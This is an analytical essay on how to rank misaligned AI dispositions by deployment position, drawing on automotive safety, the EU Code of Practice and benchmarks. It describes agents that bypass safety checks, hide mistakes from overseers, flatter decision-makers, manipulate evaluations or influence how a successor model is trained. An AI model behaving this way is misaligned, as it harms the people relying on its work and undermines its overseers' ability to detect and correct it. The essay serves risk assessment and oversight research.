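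Severity resembles the loss per incident, and controllability resembles the unmitigated share. The scheme starts with the danger of the situation and determines how reliable the part has to be, so the failure rate isn't one of the three ranks. An AI operator can likewise set a ceiling on expected harm and calculate the highest incident rate that ceiling allows.

The analogy with car safety is limited because a misaligned AI agent, unlike a faulty brake, might hide its fault and fail more often because the situation is dangerous. Its controllability and exposure can therefore depend on the disposition itself. Engineers can also meet a strict safety level by combining parts built to less strict levels, but only if the parts are independent and different enough not to fail together. Using a second copy of the same model to check the first would not meet that condition.

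### The EU's list of risk sources

The European Commission's Code comes closest to making the distinctions in a position-based assessment. Independent experts drafted the Code, and its chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories.

Under the chapter, developers consider "model capabilities, model propensities, model affordances, and contextual factors" as possible sources of risk. The propensities include "misalignment with human intent" and acting without reasonable regard for the law. Affordances and other sources include access to tools and critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, the number of users and the vulnerability of the environment. Most of what the hospital recorded about its agent would fit on this list.

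But the Code applies to developers, who don't know every job their models will do. They have to consider the uses they can reasonably foresee and explain their assumptions about them. The risks they look for are those large enough to affect the EU as a whole, such as biological attacks or loss of control over AI. A hospital's payment errors are far below that scale, so the hospital still has to do its own assessment.

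The Code also gives position less weight when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers have to define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A developer could give a model access to payment systems and leave it in the same tier because the model's abilities hadn't changed. The new access could still require an updated report, but the developer would have to count that access towards the tier only if the developer had chosen to include a measure that reflects it.

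## Whether to rank domains or assess positions

A domain ranking still works if a change of position multiplies the harm of every disposition by the same factor. For example, if flattery does 2 units of harm a year in a chatbot and inventing sources does 5, they do 200 and 500 in a production system where both are a hundred times more harmful. A developer with time to train away only one habit should target inventing sources in both systems.

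Even if position only multiplied the harm, the operator of the production system would still need to know how large the harm would be, because they might tolerate 5 units but not 500. Somebody would therefore have to assess each position before granting access, but they wouldn't learn anything new about which habit is worse.

### When the order changes

A single ranking can fail only if dispositions and positions interact, meaning that a change of position multiplies the harm from some dispositions far more than the harm from others. Take a model that either advises a minister or runs part of a power grid. The figures are invented, and give the expected harm per 1,000 tasks:

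| Position | Flattery | Working around restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | 500 | 20 |
| Infrastructure agent | 30 | 800 |

When the model advises the minister, flattery is 25 times as harmful as working around restrictions. The minister may act on a briefing that only repeats the minister's own view, while the model has no tools and few restrictions to work around. The order reverses on the power grid, where an agent that bypasses a safety check could black out a city, but one that agrees too readily with an engineer usually does little damage.

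Tools are one likely cause of such reversals. Stein writes that an agent's underlying model determines its tendency to misbehave, and that its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions. An agent with no tools for acting can still deceive its users, so taking those tools away removes most of the harm from workarounds but hardly any from flattery.

Interaction doesn't always change the order, though. If flattery did 900 units of harm on the grid instead of 30, it would be worse than workarounds in both positions, by about 1.1-fold on the grid and 25-fold in the other position.

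A developer that wants one ranking for both positions can weight them by use. If the adviser position makes up a share *w* of all tasks, the average harm is:

*Flattery: 500w + 30(1 − w)*

*Workarounds: 20w + 800(1 − w)*

The two averages are equal when *w* is 770/1,250, or 61.6%, so flattery ranks first only if the adviser position makes up more than that share of use. At 70% the averages are 359 for flattery and 254 for workarounds, and at 50% they are 265 and 410. The threshold also depends on the harm estimates. If workarounds on the grid did 1,600 units of harm instead of 800, flattery would rank first only above 76.6%.

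The average can be a poor guide for either customer. If use is split evenly between them, a developer that can fix only one habit should fix workarounds, which leaves an average harm of 265. This barely helps the ministry, where workarounds caused only 20 of the 520 units of harm. If the developer could train a separate version for each position and fix the worse habit in each, the average would fall to 25, so most of the 265 comes from using one ranking for two different jobs.

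Ranking whole subject areas is even coarser. Dishonesty, for example, includes both flattery, which matters more in a ministry, and inventing experimental results, which matters more in a laboratory.

Nobody has good data on how often such reversals happen. The closest finding so far is that staying within an assigned task, usually a safe habit in a lone agent, let a dangerous medical program through in a team. To learn more, testers would have to measure the same dispositions in several positions. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned agents, is a step in that direction. It places agents in industries where AI could have a large impact. Each test combines instructions for the agent with a threat to the agent and an opportunity to misbehave that suit the setting. The opportunities fall into seven categories, such as manipulating an evaluation or influencing how people train a successor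 model.

Comparing the same category across industries could show whether the order of incident rates changes. It wouldn't settle which disposition does more harm, because harm also depends on the loss per incident and how much of that loss people prevent.

### Arguments for assessing positions

The most practical argument for assessing positions is that an operator learns what to restrict. A power company that knows only that dishonesty ranks above resource-seeking can't work out which permission to remove. If it traces how its agent could get around a safety check, it may find a credential the agent doesn't need.

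Engineers have long assessed the risks of physical machines in the settings where they are used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on how hard it can push. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. An engineer working from a general ranking of the robot's faults would not arrive at both safeguards.

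But the assessor still has to know which faults to look for. A power company that has never heard of models bypassing checks may not test for it, so it needs a list of known faults. Restricting access also works much better for the grid than for the ministry. The ministry's adviser does its harm through the briefings it writes, and the ministry can't stop the model from writing them without ending its use as an adviser.

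Stix and colleagues give a different reason to start with context and access: deployers can limit them while researchers still disagree about capabilities and propensities. They think a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", but researchers disagree on basic questions, such as whether a model must be able to copy itself before it could cause a loss of control by surviving and adapting on its own.

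AI companies also disagree on where the danger starts. Anthropic has defined a threshold for automated AI research that is met when a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind has defined one that is met when AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. A model could cross one threshold without crossing the other, and neither company framed its threshold in terms of losing control. Stix and colleagues also found no accepted way to add up several moderate capabilities that might be dangerous together.

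Propensities are becoming easier to measure, which weakens the argument somewhat. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a task that it can complete with either a safe tool or a harmful one, then increases the pressure in steps until the agent uses the harmful tool or the steps run out. The harmful tools only simulate dangerous capabilities, so the test can measure what a model would choose to do even if it doesn't yet have the real ability. Developers can compare how often different models choose the harmful tool, but the test doesn't establish what rate is too high, which is a large part of the disagreement that Stix and colleagues describe.

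Stix and colleagues' argument is also too narrow to support position-based assessment in general. They focus on loss of control and deliberately leave out smaller failures, such as a deleted database. An operator can often estimate the rate and damage of these smaller failures from its own records, so it has less reason to set dispositions aside. Stix and colleagues call their approach "complementary" and doubt that it will be enough in the long run.

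Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the title of *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that people usually have to specify a context before they can ask a meaningful safety question. Their example is a phishing email, which tries to get someone to open a malicious link. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model writing the email. The model could not refuse all such emails without also refusing ordinary ones, so they recommend putting most defences elsewhere, such as in software that scans incoming mail.

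This argument is strong for misuse but weaker for misalignment. An agent that gets around a hold usually knows about the hold. It has the information it needs to behave better, so training could teach it to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument probably applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. They also say that aligning models is not useless.

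Cullen O'Keefe replied to them directly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), which argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or in how people deploy it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. The power grid and the ministry fit this view because the power company can remove a credential today, while the ministry depends much more on the developer to train a model that doesn't flatter.

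### Arguments for ranking domains

A developer has to choose what to train against before customers have given the model any jobs. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing weaker models before a major training run, and delaying or pausing the run if the results are worrying enough. At that stage the developer can't yet assess the model's position or access, but a ranking of domains at least gives the training team somewhere to start.

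However, the developer usually knows something about where the model will be used, because it can look at how customers use its current models and how its own staff plan to use the new one. When developers test a model, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in the EU's Code of Practice already expects them to consider the products they plan for it and known products that use similar models. A developer could use the same information to weight its ranking. The ranking would then be based on estimates of harm in real positions, with subject areas used only to organise it.

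The amount of work is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to replace rankings altogether. Ten dispositions in 1,000 positions make 10,000 combinations, and many deployers aren't ready to assess even their own combinations. *AURA* (2025), which proposes a method for scoring the risks of AI agents, cites a finding that fewer than 10% of organisations have robust governance frameworks for deploying AI. It also concludes that the field lacks a unified, tested framework for assessing agents in place and at scale. A small company told to assess every position from scratch might do it badly or not at all.

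Grouping similar positions would cut the work a lot. For instance, most coding agents that can edit a test server but not a live one could share an assessment, with a short check for anything unusual. A context-free assessment may also take a lot of work if people do it properly. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor whose makers wanted to analyse its safety without knowing which car it would go into. A car might have a motor for each wheel, a motor for each front wheel and one on the back axle, or motors only at the back. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a ranking that takes little work probably leaves most of them out.

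Another argument for ranking domains is that nobody knows what positions a model will fill in future. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users may find new applications after release, which no developer can fully anticipate. Even a careful assessment of today's positions could therefore miss one that becomes important later.

A domain ranking has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Anyone who ranks flattery above workarounds has assumed something about how people will use the model, even if they never wrote it down. In the invented example, the order reverses if the adviser position falls from 70% of use to 50%, even if the model stays the same. Agents' access has been growing, so a ranking from the chatbot era may well put workarounds too low. If the developer writes down the shares of use it assumed, it can at least notice when they are out of date.

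Access can also change after an assessment, and Stix and colleagues argue that people must reassess whether the system could cause a loss of control after every such change. This is a good argument for fixing dispositions in training, because the fix applies in every system that uses the model, unlike a restriction on one system. But the fix may not hold in every situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in scenarios unlike those in its training, so a developer that has trained a habit away still needs to check the model in new kinds of positions.

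Finally, some dispositions may be serious in almost every position. Hiding mistakes from the people responsible for the model is probably one, because it makes every other fault harder to catch. Suppose it did 600 units of harm in the ministry and 900 on the grid. It would be worse than both flattery and workarounds in each position, so the developer could work on it first without forecasting how people would use the model.

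Shevlane and colleagues focused on models because of a related worry. They thought rules for high-risk applications would not be enough, because a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks "even in seemingly low-risk domains".

Calling a disposition serious everywhere means it is serious in every position a model might hold, so someone has to check the claim against a varied set of positions. Even if the claim is true, operators still need to know how much harm the disposition could do in the position they give the model before they decide what to spend on safeguards.

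### Using both

These arguments support replacing a fixed ranking of subject areas, but not giving up rankings. Developers need to rank their priorities for training, and deployers need to assess their own position before they grant access. The same estimates can serve both purposes.

The developer would start by grouping the positions it expects the model to fill. It would then estimate the harm each disposition could do in each group and weight the results by expected use. If it expects 70% of use to be advice and 30% to be work on the grid, the invented figures give this ranking:

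| Disposition | Adviser | Infrastructure agent | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding mistakes | 600 | 900 | 690 |
| Flattery | 500 | 30 | 359 |
| Working around restrictions | 20 | 800 | 254 |

Hiding mistakes is the clear priority. The order of the other two is much less certain, because any adviser share from 50% to 75% might be a reasonable forecast, and the threshold is in the middle of that range. The developer could treat them as roughly equal and start with whichever is easier to fix.

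The power company shouldn't rely on the last column, which puts workarounds at the bottom even though they do more than 25 times as much harm as flattery in the company's own position. It should go through the assessment steps for its own agent before letting the agent switch any equipment.

An average can also hide a rare position in which a disposition does severe harm. If a disposition does 5 units of harm in 999 out of every 1,000 uses and 100,000 in the remaining one, its average is about 105, which is lower than that of all three dispositions in the table. The developer should list such cases separately and decide whether to train against the disposition anyway or forbid that use.

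Anthropic has already combined evidence about a model with evidence about its position. For each route to catastrophe in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the company considered how much reassurance came from the general capabilities of its model Claude Opus 4, and how much from the model's goals, values and propensities. It also considered its own ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and factors specific to that route. It focused on use inside Anthropic or a major government, where it thought the model was likely to have the most power to act.

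This let Anthropic reuse what it knew about the model while still examining how each route differed. Some of its evidence, for example, was strongly reassuring about harms that would require long, reliable work without detection, but less so about harms from a single action. The list of routes may be incomplete, which is a common weakness of this kind of method, and the method can't replace a power company's own assessment of systems Anthropic has never seen.

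McDermid and colleagues propose letting the two sides share the work by building an AI system's *safety case* out of modules. A safety case, which companies in many industries have to write, is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. One module would cover the general-purpose model, including its risky capabilities and test results, and another would cover the system around it, including its hazards, monitoring and human oversight. If the power company bought a different model, it could replace the first module and then check whether the second still held.

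### Who decides, and what they don't know

Developers and deployers control different things, and each lacks information that the other has:

| | Developer | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decides | What to train against, when to delay a model, which uses to forbid | What access to grant, who checks the work, when to withdraw access |
| Usually knows | How it trained the model, test results, problems that several customers have reported | Its own systems, staff, backups and likely losses |
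| Often doesn't know | What a customer's credentials allow, who acts on the output | How the model behaves elsewhere, what changed in the latest version |

An AI company that uses its own model for research is both developer and deployer. It has fewer gaps in its knowledge, but no outside customer to refuse the model if the evidence looks weak.

Published test results give a deployer only some of the information it needs. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited eleven widely used sets of tests and found that none scored whether a model's answers help people check them. A ministry choosing an adviser would want to know this, because it affects how many misleading briefings its staff will catch. Vishwarupe and colleagues would keep tests that assess the model by itself, but they recommend publishing a profile of results instead of a single score.

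Developers could also tell deployers how a model tends to go wrong. McDermid and colleagues suggest general categories, such as reward hacking, which deployers would translate into specific hazards using a method adapted from the process industries. In that method, engineers go through a list of prompts, asking what would happen if something didn't occur, occurred when it shouldn't, occurred too much, or was replaced by the wrong thing.

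For the power company, a tendency to work around restrictions might lead the agent to fail to request an approval, switch off a line without one, cut more power than the engineer approved, or record the wrong line in the log. Each failure suggests a different safeguard. McDermid and colleagues present this kind of analysis as a subject for research, and warn that doing it by hand won't be feasible because these models have so many uses and change so fast.

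Developers also need information from their customers, because they can't weight a ranking by use without knowing what access customers have granted. Under the Code, developers should recognise the importance of cooperating with the companies that build on their models, including through agreements to share information about risks. A power company has good reasons not to describe the weak points of its control system, but it could report that its agent can switch equipment without human approval, which would be enough for the developer to put the company in the right group.

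Some risks are visible to neither the developer nor the company using its model. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. A railway would see only its own system, and the developer might not know how many transport companies depend on its model. They suggest that existing regulators should handle AI within their own industries, while a national AI regulator looks for risks that cross industries. A shipping regulator, for example, would assess a model that plans voyages, but it has neither the authority nor the staff to investigate what the same model does in hospitals.

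Sharing the decisions also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor think people like to treat safety as a property of the model partly because it keeps accountability simple: a company would be liable only if its model failed to meet a guarantee. A workable rule for misalignment might be to hold each side responsible for what it knew and could have changed. If a developer knew that its model bypassed safety checks and didn't tell the power company, the developer should answer for the blackout. If the power company was told and still gave the agent an unrestricted credential, most of the responsibility moves to the power company.
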